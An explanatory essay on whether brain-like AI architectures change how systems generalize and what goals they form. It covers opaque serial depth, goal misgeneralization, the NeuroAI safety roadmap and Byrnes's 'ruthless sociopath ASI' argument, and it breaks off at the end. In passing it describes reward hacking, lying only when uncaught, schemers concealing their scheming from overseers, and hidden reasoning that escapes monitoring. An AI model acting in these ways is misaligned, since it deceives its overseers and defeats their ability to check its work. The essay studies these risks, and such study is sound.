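# Whether architectural differences from the brain predict how AI systems generalize and what goals they form

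## How a transformer differs from a cerebral cortex

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and much of perception, planning and language depends on it. A transformer is the type of artificial neural network used in nearly all large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. Both consist of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths change with learning. But cortical areas send signals back to the areas they receive input from, and neurons within an area form loops, while a standard transformer passes each piece of text through its layers once, from first to last.

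People who study AI safety disagree about whether the architectural differences between transformers and the cortex matter for alignment, an AI system's pursuit of what its developers and users intend. Some expect a more brain-like system to be easier to trust, some expect it to be more dangerous, and others think the data and rewards used in training will far outweigh any effect of architecture. The dispute is largely about generalization, which is how a trained system behaves on inputs its training did not include.

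### One token through a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of two models that anyone can download. The example below follows the last token of "The cup on the table is" through the larger model.

The model has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. A lookup table turns "is" into a list of 2,880 numbers, the token's embedding. The list then goes through 36 layers, each of which adds something to it. A layer has two parts, and the first is attention, the only place where information passes from one token to another. Attention happens in 64 parallel "heads". Each head computes a query $q$ from the list for "is", and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from the list for every token $j$ that it can see. In the standard form, the weight that the head puts on token $j$ is

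$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query, here 64. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. A head that links verbs to their subjects would put most of its weight on "cup", and so bring information about the cup into the list for "is". (OpenAI's models add a learned term to the denominator, which lets a head pay attention to nothing at all.) Half of the layers look back over only 128 tokens. The others can look back over the whole text, up to 131,072 tokens.

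The second part of the layer works on each token's list separately. In gpt-oss-120b, it consists of 128 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks four of them for each token and blends their outputs. The model therefore uses only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters on each token. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling step then draws one token, perhaps "red".

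Within a forward pass, information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward along the text, never from a higher layer to a lower one. Layer 10, for example, can use what layers 1 to 9 have computed for the current token and earlier ones, but not what layer 11 has computed for any of them.

### Recurrence through written output

Once the model has produced "red", that token joins the text and the model runs again on the longer sequence. What the later layers computed can now reach the first layer, but only if the token expresses it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that this is the only route from later layers to earlier ones in a standard transformer. A language model is therefore feedforward (signals pass through each stage once) while it produces a single token, but recurrent across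 tokens, because it reuses its earlier output as input.

Before answering, reasoning models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary text, and feed each token back through all the layers as they write. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the smaller gpt-oss model writes an average of more than 20,000 tokens per problem. It has 24 layers, so it performs almost half a million layer applications in sequence, compared with 24 in a single pass.

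Unlike cortical feedback, a transformer's feedback has to pass through one token at a time, which limits how much it can carry. One token out of 201,088 carries less than 18 bits of information, while a list of 2,880 numbers at 16 bits each takes up about 46,000 bits. Attention makes up for some of this, because later tokens can look up what a layer computed for earlier ones, but that information enters at the same layer and only moves up from there.

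A transformer's route for long serial computation also runs through text that people can read, and much of the safety interest in recurrence comes from this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a network can perform between two points that people can read. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens, this depth grows as $O(L(\log T + \log D))$. For a network that carries a hidden state from token to token, it grows as $O((L+T)\log D)$, which is roughly proportional to the length of the text when the text is long. They calculate an upper bound of 11,662 elementary steps for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, at its maximum text length. Doubling that length would add 20 steps to the bound.

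*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related measure and finds that across open models it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Some newer designs depart from this pattern. The *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) passes a hidden state from one token to the next alongside the text. Looped transformers apply the same layers several times before each output. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reported that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way, but Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it.

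### One image through the visual cortex

Suppose a person glances at a cup half hidden behind a book. Signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, and reach the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. This takes 55 to 70 milliseconds in humans, according to *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*. From V1 they run forward through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). *Modulatory feedback determines attentional object segmentation* describes how neurons in V1 respond to simple features in small patches of the scene, while neurons further along respond to parts of objects and to whole objects. Within 150 milliseconds, IT neurons encode what the object is in a form that stays stable across changes in size and position, according to *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*.

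So far this looks much like a pass through a transformer's layers. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* argues that the first forward wave is enough to recognize objects at least crudely, probably with no more than one or two spikes from each neuron involved.

Almost every cortical area that receives connections from another area also sends connections back to it, write O'Reilly, Wyatte and colleagues (2013) in *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, and in the visual pathway the backward connections are about as dense as the forward ones. Loops within an area and between nearby areas act first. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* found a first wave of activity that peaked at about 100 milliseconds, late enough for local loops to contribute but too early for much feedback from the top of the hierarchy. Long-distance feedback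 follows, and *Feedforward and feedback processes in vision* associates it with attention. The forward sweep takes roughly 200 milliseconds to recruit the whole hierarchy, and *Recurrent processes support a cascade of hierarchical decisions* notes that neural responses to an image generally last longer than that.

Neuroscientists still disagree about what feedback in the cortex is for. O'Reilly and colleagues argue that the brain needs little feedback to recognize an isolated object in clear view. When a cup is half hidden, they suggest, the first sweep of signals up through the visual areas carries only fragments of it. Higher areas, which have learned what cups look like, then send signals back down that help lower areas fill in the missing parts. In a transformer, later layers can't send signals back to earlier ones within a single pass.

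Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) explain in *Going in circles is the way forward* that any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps can be "unrolled" into a feedforward network that computes the same thing. The unrolled network contains one copy of the original for each step, with every connection pointing forward from one copy to the next. Recurrence therefore adds nothing to what a network of unlimited size could compute in principle, but it does change what is practical. The unrolled version may be far too large to build or to fit in a skull, and its depth is fixed, whereas a recurrent network can run longer on a harder image.

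Recurrence also constrains what a network can learn, because every copy in the unrolled network has the same connection strengths. The network must learn one operation that works when repeated, which rules out many solutions that a feedforward network of equal depth could learn. This constraint is one plausible way that architecture could affect what a system learns from given data.

### Architecture, learning rule and training signal

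An AI system can be "brain-like" in several ways. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist writing in the magazine Asterisk, divides modern AI research into three ingredients: architectures, learning rules and training signals. The architecture, which is all this section has covered so far, is the pattern of connections and the order in which signals pass along them. The learning rule is the procedure that changes connection strengths in response to error or reward. The training signal is the quantity that the learning rule is meant to improve.

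For a transformer, all of these are known exactly, at least to its developer. The learning rule is gradient descent. For each connection strength, or weight, an algorithm calculates how a small change would alter the error and shifts the weight in the direction that reduces it. The training signal is at first how accurately the model predicts the next token, over trillions of tokens in the case of gpt-oss. Later it includes reward, for example for solving math and coding problems.

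Neither the learning rule nor the training signal is settled for the cortex. One candidate for the learning rule is predictive coding, the theory that higher areas predict the activity of lower ones and that the prediction errors drive learning. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesized that the brain has many training signals, which differ from region to region and change over development. In a later essay, Marblestone judges that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, and that they have the most left to learn from neuroscience about training signals.

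An argument about one ingredient does not carry over to the others. Engineers could add feedback connections to a language model and keep training it to predict text, or they could leave the transformer unchanged and train it on something like the rewards that shape a child. Both systems would be more brain-like than today's, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to pursue similar goals. The ingredients can also be hard to separate. In the computer model of vision that O'Reilly and colleagues built, the feedback connections carry the error signals from which the network learns, so removing them before training also changes the learning rule.

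Brains also never stop learning, whereas a deployed language model's weights usually stay as training left them. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The model can use whatever is in its current context but loses it when the session ends. In people, new memories begin to stabilize soon after an experience, and during sleep the hippocampus replays recent events while the neocortex slowly absorbs them.

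A language model usually has a training period followed by a period of use, so one can ask how it behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. A person has no such boundary between learning and use. Some exceptions are appearing among AI systems. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that diagnosed its own failures and edited its weights without gradient descent, which made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. An AI system that learned continually would also lack the boundary, and tests of its goals at release might be poor evidence of its goals a year later.

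### The robot and the red cups

Suppose engineers reward a robot for fetching cups in a kitchen where every cup is red and nothing else is, and train it until it succeeds every time. "Fetch the cup" and "fetch the red thing" would have earned the same reward in every trial, so the data doesn't favor either. Which one the robot learns depends on its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, a network that extracts color in its first layer and shape only after many layers might favor "fetch the red thing".

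The engineers now move the robot to a second kitchen with a blue cup and a red ball. This situation is out of distribution, meaning it differs in kind from the training data.

| What the robot does | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Brings the blue cup | It learned the intended goal |
| Brings the red ball | It learned a different goal that matched the intended one during training |
| Reaches for the blue cup and drops it | It has the intended goal but lacks the skill |
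| Brings nothing | Unclear: it may have learned "red cup", or it may be unable to cope with the new room |

Fetching the ball is a case of goal misgeneralization, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines as an agent keeping its capabilities out of distribution but pursuing the wrong goal. In the paper's best-known example, an agent trained to collect coins in a video game could still solve new levels but did not try to collect the coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition to all learning systems and makes it stricter. The system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, and its behavior must be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other one. To apply this definition to the robot that brings nothing, we would also need to check whether it can pick up and carry a blue cup. The definition does not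 require a system to represent or "desire" a goal internally, so it applies equally well to networks with very different internal structures.

### What it would mean for architecture to predict generalization

An experiment could test whether architecture predicts generalization by varying the architecture, holding the data, learning rule and training signal fixed, and comparing behavior out of distribution. With the robot, this means training feedforward and recurrent versions in the red-cup kitchen, a hundred times each from different random starting weights, and keeping only those that reliably fetch cups there. The experimenter then counts how many of each kind bring the ball in the second kitchen. If 70 of the feedforward robots do and only 20 of the recurrent ones, architecture predicts which goal the robot acquires, whereas roughly equal counts would mean it does not. If adding a few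 blue cups to the training kitchen brings both counts close to zero, architecture has an effect but the data matters more.

Some real experiments come close to this design. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, for example, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the same set of invented facts and varied how many times the layers repeat. Many comparisons are looser. O'Reilly and colleagues tested their recurrent vision model on new examples of 100 kinds of object, and it named 92.2% of them correctly. A feedforward network with the same layers scored 88.6%. A second feedforward network, with different starting weights and with inputs filtered as in the recurrent model, scored 94.6%, so differences unrelated to feedback were enough to reverse the ranking.

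Size is another confound, because a recurrent network performs more steps on each image than a feedforward network with the same layers, and may have more parameters too. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) added layers to feedforward networks until their parameter counts roughly matched those of recurrent ones. Across their 15 networks, accuracy on degraded images depended mostly on size, and architecture seemed to play no role.

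Researchers cannot raise a brain on a transformer's data with a transformer's learning rule, so the available evidence comes from artificial networks with individual cortical features and from measures of brain similarity, which compare a model's internal activity with recordings from brains. Drawing a conclusion about "brain-like AI" as a whole from either kind of evidence requires extrapolation, especially when the network classifies photographs and the conclusion is about the goals of an autonomous agent.

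What the experimenter measures also matters. Recognizing a half-hidden cup, following a longer chain of inference and using less energy are matters of competence. Four outcomes bear more directly on alignment: which goal the system pursues, whether its intended behavior holds up under strange or hostile inputs (robustness), whether it is honest, and whether people can inspect its reasoning. A lack of robustness can be a competence problem, as when a robot mistakes a bowl for a cup in poor light, or an alignment problem, as when a chatbot drops its safety rules when a request comes in an odd format. The underlying weakness may be similar in both cases.

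Greater competence can even make alignment worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with an internal model of the world and a learned model of reward. If the reward model is biased, a better world model may only help the system plan more competently toward the wrong goal. Similarly, sharper vision would make the ball-fetching robot bring the ball more reliably. An architecture that generalizes better on puzzles or pictures could therefore be better or worse for alignment, depending on which goal it generalizes.

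Among the four outcomes, whether people can inspect a system's reasoning is unusual because the architecture partly determines it before training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures, because a model that can carry out long computations internally depends less on writing them down. Sheffield and colleagues propose a measure that requires only the architecture, the training recipe and the planned conditions of use. They present it as a proxy, since later training can make a model's written reasoning harder to follow without changing the model's depth.

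## The case that brain-like AI would be easier to trust

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat recurrence as a drawback for safety. Some researchers who come to AI safety from neuroscience instead expect the brain to be a source of safety. The fullest statement of their case is *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of about 100 pages whose fifteen authors include Marblestone.

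Mineault and colleagues start from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People can cope with situations far from anything they have met before, explore new places without too much danger, work out what a speaker means by an ambiguous request, and cooperate under laws they have made together. The researchers argue that these abilities depend on the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, and that evolution built strong constraints into the brain that let people learn from a society and take part in it. If neuroscientists could find those constraints and work out how the brain implements them, engineers could build them into AI.

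This is a claim about inductive bias. Mineault and colleagues suppose that only a small share of the systems that could behave intelligently would be safe for people to live with. Each constraint taken from the brain, such as its wiring or activity, would rule out some candidates, and the hope is that most of these would be unsafe. They write that this premise "will need careful examination".

One of their examples is an image classifier that labels a cow on sand as a camel because it has learned to rely on backgrounds. They call this an "alien error", a mistake that no person or animal would make. Animal vision evolved to pick out predators, prey and mates against any background, so it gives backgrounds less weight. Developers can fix any one alien error, but they can't list them all in advance. The robot from the red-cup kitchen has a similar problem. If it shared the human tendency to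 sort objects by shape and use, it would be more likely to bring the blue cup.

### What engineers would copy

Mineault and colleagues sort their proposals by three aims from a framework DeepMind published in 2018: robustness, specification and assurance. Specification means getting a system to do what people mean, not just what they literally asked for or rewarded. Assurance means being able to check that the system works as intended. For the robot, robustness would be coping with a dark kitchen, and specification would be going after cups rather than red things. Assurance would mean that the engineers could find out, before they sold the robot, which of the two it had learned to go after. A few proposals aim to simulate a whole mind and so inherit all of its properties at once.

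| Proposal | Aim | What engineers would take from the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Build models that predict how sensory neurons respond, then study why they are robust | Robustness | The way sensory areas represent the world |
| Train AI partly on brain recordings | Specification, robustness | A training signal |
| Infer what the brain's reward system rewards | Specification | A training signal |
| Train AI on tasks in roughly the order evolution met them | Specification | A training history |
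| Learn human inductive biases from behavior on many tasks | Simulation, assurance | Built-in assumptions about the world |
| Simulate an animal or person from behavior, brain activity and body | Simulation | Behavior, activity and a body |
| Simulate a brain neuron by neuron | Simulation | Wiring and cell properties |
| Inspect artificial networks with neuroscience methods | Assurance | Research tools only |

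Only the neuron-by-neuron simulation would directly copy the cortex's connections, including its feedback connections. The models of sensory neurons can be ordinary convolutional networks or transformers. So a transformer trained on rewards inferred from the brain would count as progress on this program, but it is unclear whether a looped language model trained only on text would. Most of the case for "brain-like" AI in this sense concerns training signals and learned representations, and it gives only modest support to adding recurrence.

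### Do people generalize well in the way that matters?

People do well at perception. An attacker can change a photograph of a chihuahua so slightly that no person notices, but a standard image classifier will confidently label it a microwave. People also recognize a pink elephant the first time they see one, because they can combine a familiar shape with a familiar color.

The human lead in reasoning has shrunk since the roadmap came out. Mineault and colleagues cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, as a test on which people far outperformed language models. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. "Humans generalize better than AI" is therefore no longer a safe assumption for every kind of task. The result doesn't show whether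 brain-like architecture helps, since the Astra models may themselves be partly looped.

For alignment, it matters less whether people keep their skills in new conditions than whether they keep behaving well, and here the human record is mixed. People deceive each other, fight wars and abuse power. Mineault and colleagues raise much of this objection themselves. They note that humans favor their own family and group, that they reason with shortcuts that leave them open to manipulation, and that exceptionally intelligent people are no more ethical than others. An official may be honest in a junior post but corrupt once nobody can remove him. His skills carry over to the new situation but his good conduct doesn't, which looks a lot like goal misgeneralization. A powerful AI system would be in the senior official's position, while most of our reassuring experience of people comes from those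 in something like the junior post.

Their answer is to copy only selected properties. They would keep robust perception, the capacity for cooperation, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want), and leave out known flaws such as aggression and power-seeking. They reject copying a whole admirable person, partly because a copy with slightly wrong details or different experiences might turn out differently, just as identical twins can lead very different lives.

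Selective copying seems reasonable for perception, since recognizing a cup in poor light doesn't require ambition or spite. It is harder for social abilities, because a person needs theory of mind to notice and correct a colleague's misunderstanding, and a con artist needs it to create one. Selection also requires knowing which properties of the brain matter for safety, which Mineault and colleagues concede is very difficult to forecast. For that reason they recommend studying the brain at several levels of detail, which is sensible but doesn't yet settle which properties to copy.

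### Is the architecture responsible?

Even where people generalize well, the brain's architecture is only one possible explanation. Others include long childhoods, teachers, and laws that punish people. Mineault and colleagues say human capacities for cooperation emerge "in part" from the brain's architecture, and the example of identical twins suggests how much experience could also contribute.

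In the roadmap's section on evolution, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues more specifically for innate structure. Listing every connection in a human brain could take as many as $10^{15}$ bits, but the genome holds about one gigabyte, which is less than $10^{10}$ bits. The genome therefore can't store a wiring diagram, only general rules for growing one. Zador argues that this compression filters out quirks that happen to work in one setting and keeps what works widely. If he is right, people generalize well partly because they begin life with a compact and heavily tested set of rules. But those rules cover wiring, learning and basic drives together, and the argument doesn't show which of these helps people generalize or give any particular reason to credit feedback connections.

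On goals, the roadmap emphasizes reward more than architecture. It discusses Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips converts everything on Earth, including people, into them. Many human rewards fade as a need is met. Water, for example, stops being rewarding once a thirsty person has drunk enough. Mineault and colleagues suggest that a system with rewards of this kind would get less reward from each additional paperclip and would probably stop well short of catastrophe. That may be right, but the protection in this example comes from the training signal, and engineers could give a fading reward to a standard transformer too.

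### Does copying carry the benefit over?

Mineault and colleagues tested this last step on a small scale. Several groups had already used recordings from animals' visual areas to make image classifiers more robust, with gains of 9 to 37 percentage points on corrupted or attacked images. Nobody could say why this worked, and real recordings are scarce, so Mineault's team used an artificial network in place of the brain and studied how its robustness transferred to a second network.

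They first trained a small "teacher" network on inputs altered to fool it, a method called adversarial training, until it resisted such attacks. They then trained "student" networks on simple synthetic data. Some students learned only from the teacher's labels. Others also had to match the teacher's internal activity, so that inputs the teacher represented as similar became similar for the student too. The matching used unaltered inputs only. With the smallest training set, the results under attack were:

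| Training method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and matched internal activity | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Matching helped a good deal, apparently because it led the student to learn the teacher's strategy as well as its answers. But using adversarial training directly would have produced a more robust network. Adding matching to adversarial training gained at most one more percentage point, which developers could also get by roughly doubling their computing power. In another test, on small photographs, noise in the teacher's activity reduced the benefit and eventually eliminated it. This matters because recordings from real brains are noisy. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from neural data to robust AI is "rather narrow", though they still hope that understanding how the brain achieves robustness will inspire better algorithms.

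The teacher and student were both small networks with three convolutional layers. The student became more robust because of what it was trained to match, without any change of architecture. The experiment shows that a robust system's internal activity can be a useful training signal. It doesn't test whether copying a cortical circuit would also copy the cortex's robustness, and it concerns only perception. For values, the only evidence Mineault and colleagues cite is one attempt to train language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions, which found no benefit, perhaps for lack of data.

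Zador proposes copying the process that produced the brain instead. Suppose reaching the human way of solving a problem takes 20 yes-or-no choices. A blind search might have to try $2^{20}$ paths, about a million. If four known waypoints divide the route into five stretches of four choices each, the search needs at most $5 \times 2^4 = 80$ tries. Evolution would supply the waypoints: first moving toward food, later learning by trial and error, and later still cooperating with others. But this assumes trainers can tell when a network has reached a waypoint. Very different networks could all learn to move toward food, and an AI system could pass every stage by routes no animal took.

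### Forecasting a mind that works like ours

Another argument for trusting brain-like systems would apply even if they behaved no better than people. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. They call an AGI "neuromorphic" if engineers build it by reverse-engineering the human brain's essential computations. They think it is appropriate, and indeed crucial, to reason about such a system as if it were a person, though they grant that this is usually a mistake with machines. Researchers could compare the system's behavior with human behavior, and its mechanisms with neural ones.

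Predictable faults are easier to manage than strange ones, even when the strange ones are rarer. A company that wants to put an AI agent in sole charge of its payments knows roughly what could go wrong with a human treasurer. Some people steal when nobody checks, they often start with small sums, and audits deter them. If the agent's motives worked like a person's, the company could use that knowledge to set up audits before anything happened. An agent with unfamiliar motives might have no interest in money and yet delete the accounts for a reason nobody would have thought to guard against. Mineault and colleagues make a similar point about a self-driving car that is safer than human drivers on average but occasionally swerves into a yard and hits a child. They think the public would rightly refuse to accept it.

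This argument depends on considerable similarity, because the company can predict the agent's conduct from human psychology only if the agent's motives, how it learns and what it finds tempting resemble a person's. A visual system with feedback like the cortex's would let the company predict which objects the agent will mistake for which, but little else.

### Bostrom's worry about partial copies

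The philosopher Nick Bostrom came to nearly the opposite conclusion about neuromorphic AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared it with AI built from scratch and with whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain. According to Eth's 2017 review of these three routes, Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the least safe because it would be messier than AI built from scratch and therefore harder to align. *Neuromorphic AI*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, gives the usual reasoning. An emulation might inherit a real person's values, and a cleanly designed AI might come with theoretical guarantees, but a partial copy of the brain made by people who don't fully understand what they are copying would have neither.

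If that is right, a system that partly resembles the human brain could be less safe than one that resembles it closely or hardly at all, and engineers would probably build the partial version first. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate that mapping a whole human brain with electron microscopy would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion, although they think newer optical methods might bring this below $1 billion within ten years. Bostrom expected work on emulation to contribute to neuromorphic AI before emulation itself succeeded. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on the subject, accordingly lists less concern about neuromorphic AI as a reason to favor promoting emulation.

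Jilk and colleagues reply that no kind of AGI has the guarantees that neuromorphic AGI lacks. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a detailed version of this reply. Engineers would have to prove an AGI safe again for every new version of its code. The agents that researchers have proved things about tend to have a logical layer on top of opaque modules for perception and action, so the proofs cover what the agent intends but not what it does. A filter that blocks forbidden actions would be more practical, but it would work equally well on a neuromorphic system. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) adds that comparing every design with perfect safety diverts effort from things developers can control.

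This reply has grown stronger with time. The realistic alternative to brain-like AI today is a large transformer, whose billions of weights come from training, and nobody has proved that such a model is safe. Automated proof may reduce the work, but someone would still have to state precisely which actions in the world count as safe. The reply doesn't address the worry about values, however, because a partial copy of a brain could lack a conscience whether or not other kinds of AI had been proved safe.

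To give a brain-like AI good values, Jilk and colleagues propose building in social drives, such as caregiving and affiliation, along with rewards that fade once satisfied, and raising the system among people who set a good example. One of the paper's authors has since lost confidence in this proposal. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, he still endorses much of the logic but not the "rather optimistic conclusions". He now thinks a human-like AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. Even if it had them, he argues, people are not well aligned outside the society that keeps them in check, and an AGI would not be kept in check that way. He also observes that language models already resemble people in many ways. Since these models are transformers trained on human text, some of the predictability that Jilk and colleagues wanted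 may be available without copying the brain.

### What happens beyond human level

The forecasting argument works best for systems about as capable as people. *Beneficial Misalignment* (Cheung, 2026), a post on the blog of Tomaso Poggio's lab at MIT, gives a reason to expect the argument to run into trouble above that level. Cheung uses "misalignment" to mean a difference between an AI system's internal processing and the brain's, not disobedience. The post describes human intelligence as one small region in a space of possible abilities. For a system below or inside that region, similarity to humans is a useful sign of competence. For example, a robot that walks like a person is probably walking well. Beyond that region, Cheung argues, forcing a system to process information as people do would hold it back.

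Cheung's example is Move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. Commentators found the move bizarre, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Cheung concludes that researchers should ask whether a model achieves the goals people care about instead of whether it thinks like a person.

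One game is weak evidence for a general rule, but the claim is plausible, and it is a problem for anyone who wants brain-like AI for safety reasons, a subject Cheung does not discuss. If he is right, developers who insist on human-like processing will build less capable systems than competitors who don't. But letting the processing diverge makes a system's behavior harder to predict, just when mistakes become most harmful. People can judge a Go system by its results because each game has a clear winner within hours. If an agent redesigns a power grid, the harm might appear years later, and the people checking its plans might be unable to tell a brilliant decision from a disastrous one.

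An AI with human-like goals could still use superhuman methods. Hardly anyone watching AlphaGo could have predicted Move 37, but everyone could predict that the program would try to win, because DeepMind had trained it to do that and it could act only on the board. A general-purpose agent has many possible goals and many ways to act. Similarity to people would make such an agent predictable only if it pursued similar goals, and comparing its visual processing with a brain's would not reveal whether it does.

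## The case that brain-like AI would be more dangerous

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its ends, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies. He thinks this will happen unless researchers first invent safety techniques that don't yet exist. Like Mineault and colleagues, Byrnes thinks the human brain contains something that makes people fit to live with, but he doubts that engineers who copy the powerful parts of the brain will know how to copy that part too.

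### What Byrnes means by brain-like AGI

People have invented language, science and technology from scratch, and they can complete projects that take years. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), an earlier essay by Byrnes, attributes this to certain algorithmic tricks in the brain. He uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a future AI system that can do the same kinds of things using the same tricks. It need not imitate the electrical spikes of neurons, copy anyone's brain or have human drives. In *My AGI safety research* (December 2026), he still held that human intelligence comes from one fairly uniform learning algorithm centered on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models.

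Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be an actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learner. Suppose the robot from the red-cup kitchen were one. It would have a learned model of the kitchen that predicts what would happen if it moved the book or opened the cupboard. A learned critic would estimate how much reward each predicted outcome would bring, and an actor would learn to choose actions that the critic rates highly. After each action, a reward function written by the programmers would score the robot, and that score would correct the critic. Byrnes thinks the safety problems of brain-like AGI will resemble those of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans its moves in games using a learned model, more than those of a language model.

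Byrnes defines brain-like AI mostly by its learning algorithm and training signal, not by whether it has feedback connections. A looped language model trained only to predict text wouldn't meet the definition, while an agent that planned with a transformer as its world model might come fairly close. His argument therefore gives little reason to fear recurrence itself.

### The argument in steps

1. An AI system that could run companies for years or invent new scientific fields would be choosing actions that almost never come up by chance. Something has to explain how it finds them.
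2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the system searches for actions that bring about some outcome, or it has learned to do what skilled people would do.
3. A system that searches is ruthless by default, because it looks for whatever achieves its objective and gives no weight to anything else.
4. A system that imitates people picks up their restraint along with their skills.
5. Imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence will have to rely on search.

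Byrnes calls the search explanation "consequentialism", by which he means choosing actions for their expected results, not the moral theory of the same name.

Several readers asked how Byrnes knows there are only two explanations. He answered that ordinary programming can also produce impressive feats, though not superintelligence, and that he would have heard of any other promising approach. This answer describes the current state of the field and is weaker than the rest of his argument. One reader suggested letting a model reason at length and then training it on its best conclusions. Byrnes thinks the model would also train on its mistakes, become more confident in them, build further mistakes on them and eventually get dumber.

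### Why search would be ruthless

According to Byrnes, search turns mild aims into extreme ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes an instruction to maximize the probability that the human is happy, possibly by forcibly drugging them. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", because a reward function can only penalize lies that someone detects. If the kitchen robot gets its reward when a camera shows a cup on the table, it would also get the reward for holding a photograph of a cup in front of the camera.

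Reinforcement learning programs have sometimes satisfied their reward functions in ways their programmers didn't intend. *Foom & Doom 2* describes one that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely so that it would never lose. Researchers laughed at these cases, and many lost interest in them once language models proved able to interpret requests as people normally would. Byrnes expects such cases to return with brain-like AGI, whose reward function would be computer code. The system's desires would depend on the code as written rather than on what the programmers meant, though they might not match the code exactly.

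He is less worried than many researchers about goal misgeneralization. A robot that never stops learning would bring the red ball in the second kitchen, get no reward, and start to correct its mistake. He argues that misgeneralization matters for such a system in only two situations. In the first, the system does something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function, before it can be corrected. In the second, it deliberately avoids the experience that would correct it, as people avoid addictive drugs. This narrows the problem a good deal, but most of the actions that people fear from a superintelligence are irreversible.

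People are an obvious counterexample, since by Byrnes's own account human brains run on reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people aren't ruthless. He attributes this to social instincts in the brain's own reward function, which make kindness and fitting in feel good in themselves. He guesses that compassion and norm-following take up the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code in the genome, and he devotes much of his research to working out what those lines are. He calls the human example suggestive but not conclusive, since kindness might also require growing up with a human body in a human community.

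One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* doubted that kindness needs any special mechanism. The commenter argued that people who exploit their friends tend to lose them, so evolution favored those who really cared, and that developers could select AI systems in a similar way. Byrnes replied that developers normally write a reward function themselves instead of letting a long selection process find one. He added that a clever enough schemer can do whatever a true friend would do while anyone might be watching. He acknowledged that this second point assumes people can't read the schemer's thoughts. If they could, he expected that they would find scheming and that training against it would mostly teach the system to hide it better.

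"Ruthless by default" is thus a claim about the reward functions that people know how to write. Byrnes does not think that planning by search prevents an AI from being decent. In *Foom & Doom 2* he disagrees with people who expect a superintelligence to care only about final outcomes, and points out that someone who wants to be a good friend can put all her intelligence into being one. Another commenter observed that a planner maximizes its critic's estimate, and that the critic could in principle value promise-keeping or prudence. But a long search may also find imprudent plans that the critic rates as prudent. The commenter added that an agent must avoid this error to work in the real world at all, so developers may have to solve part of this safety problem just to build a useful product.

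### Why imitation would not be

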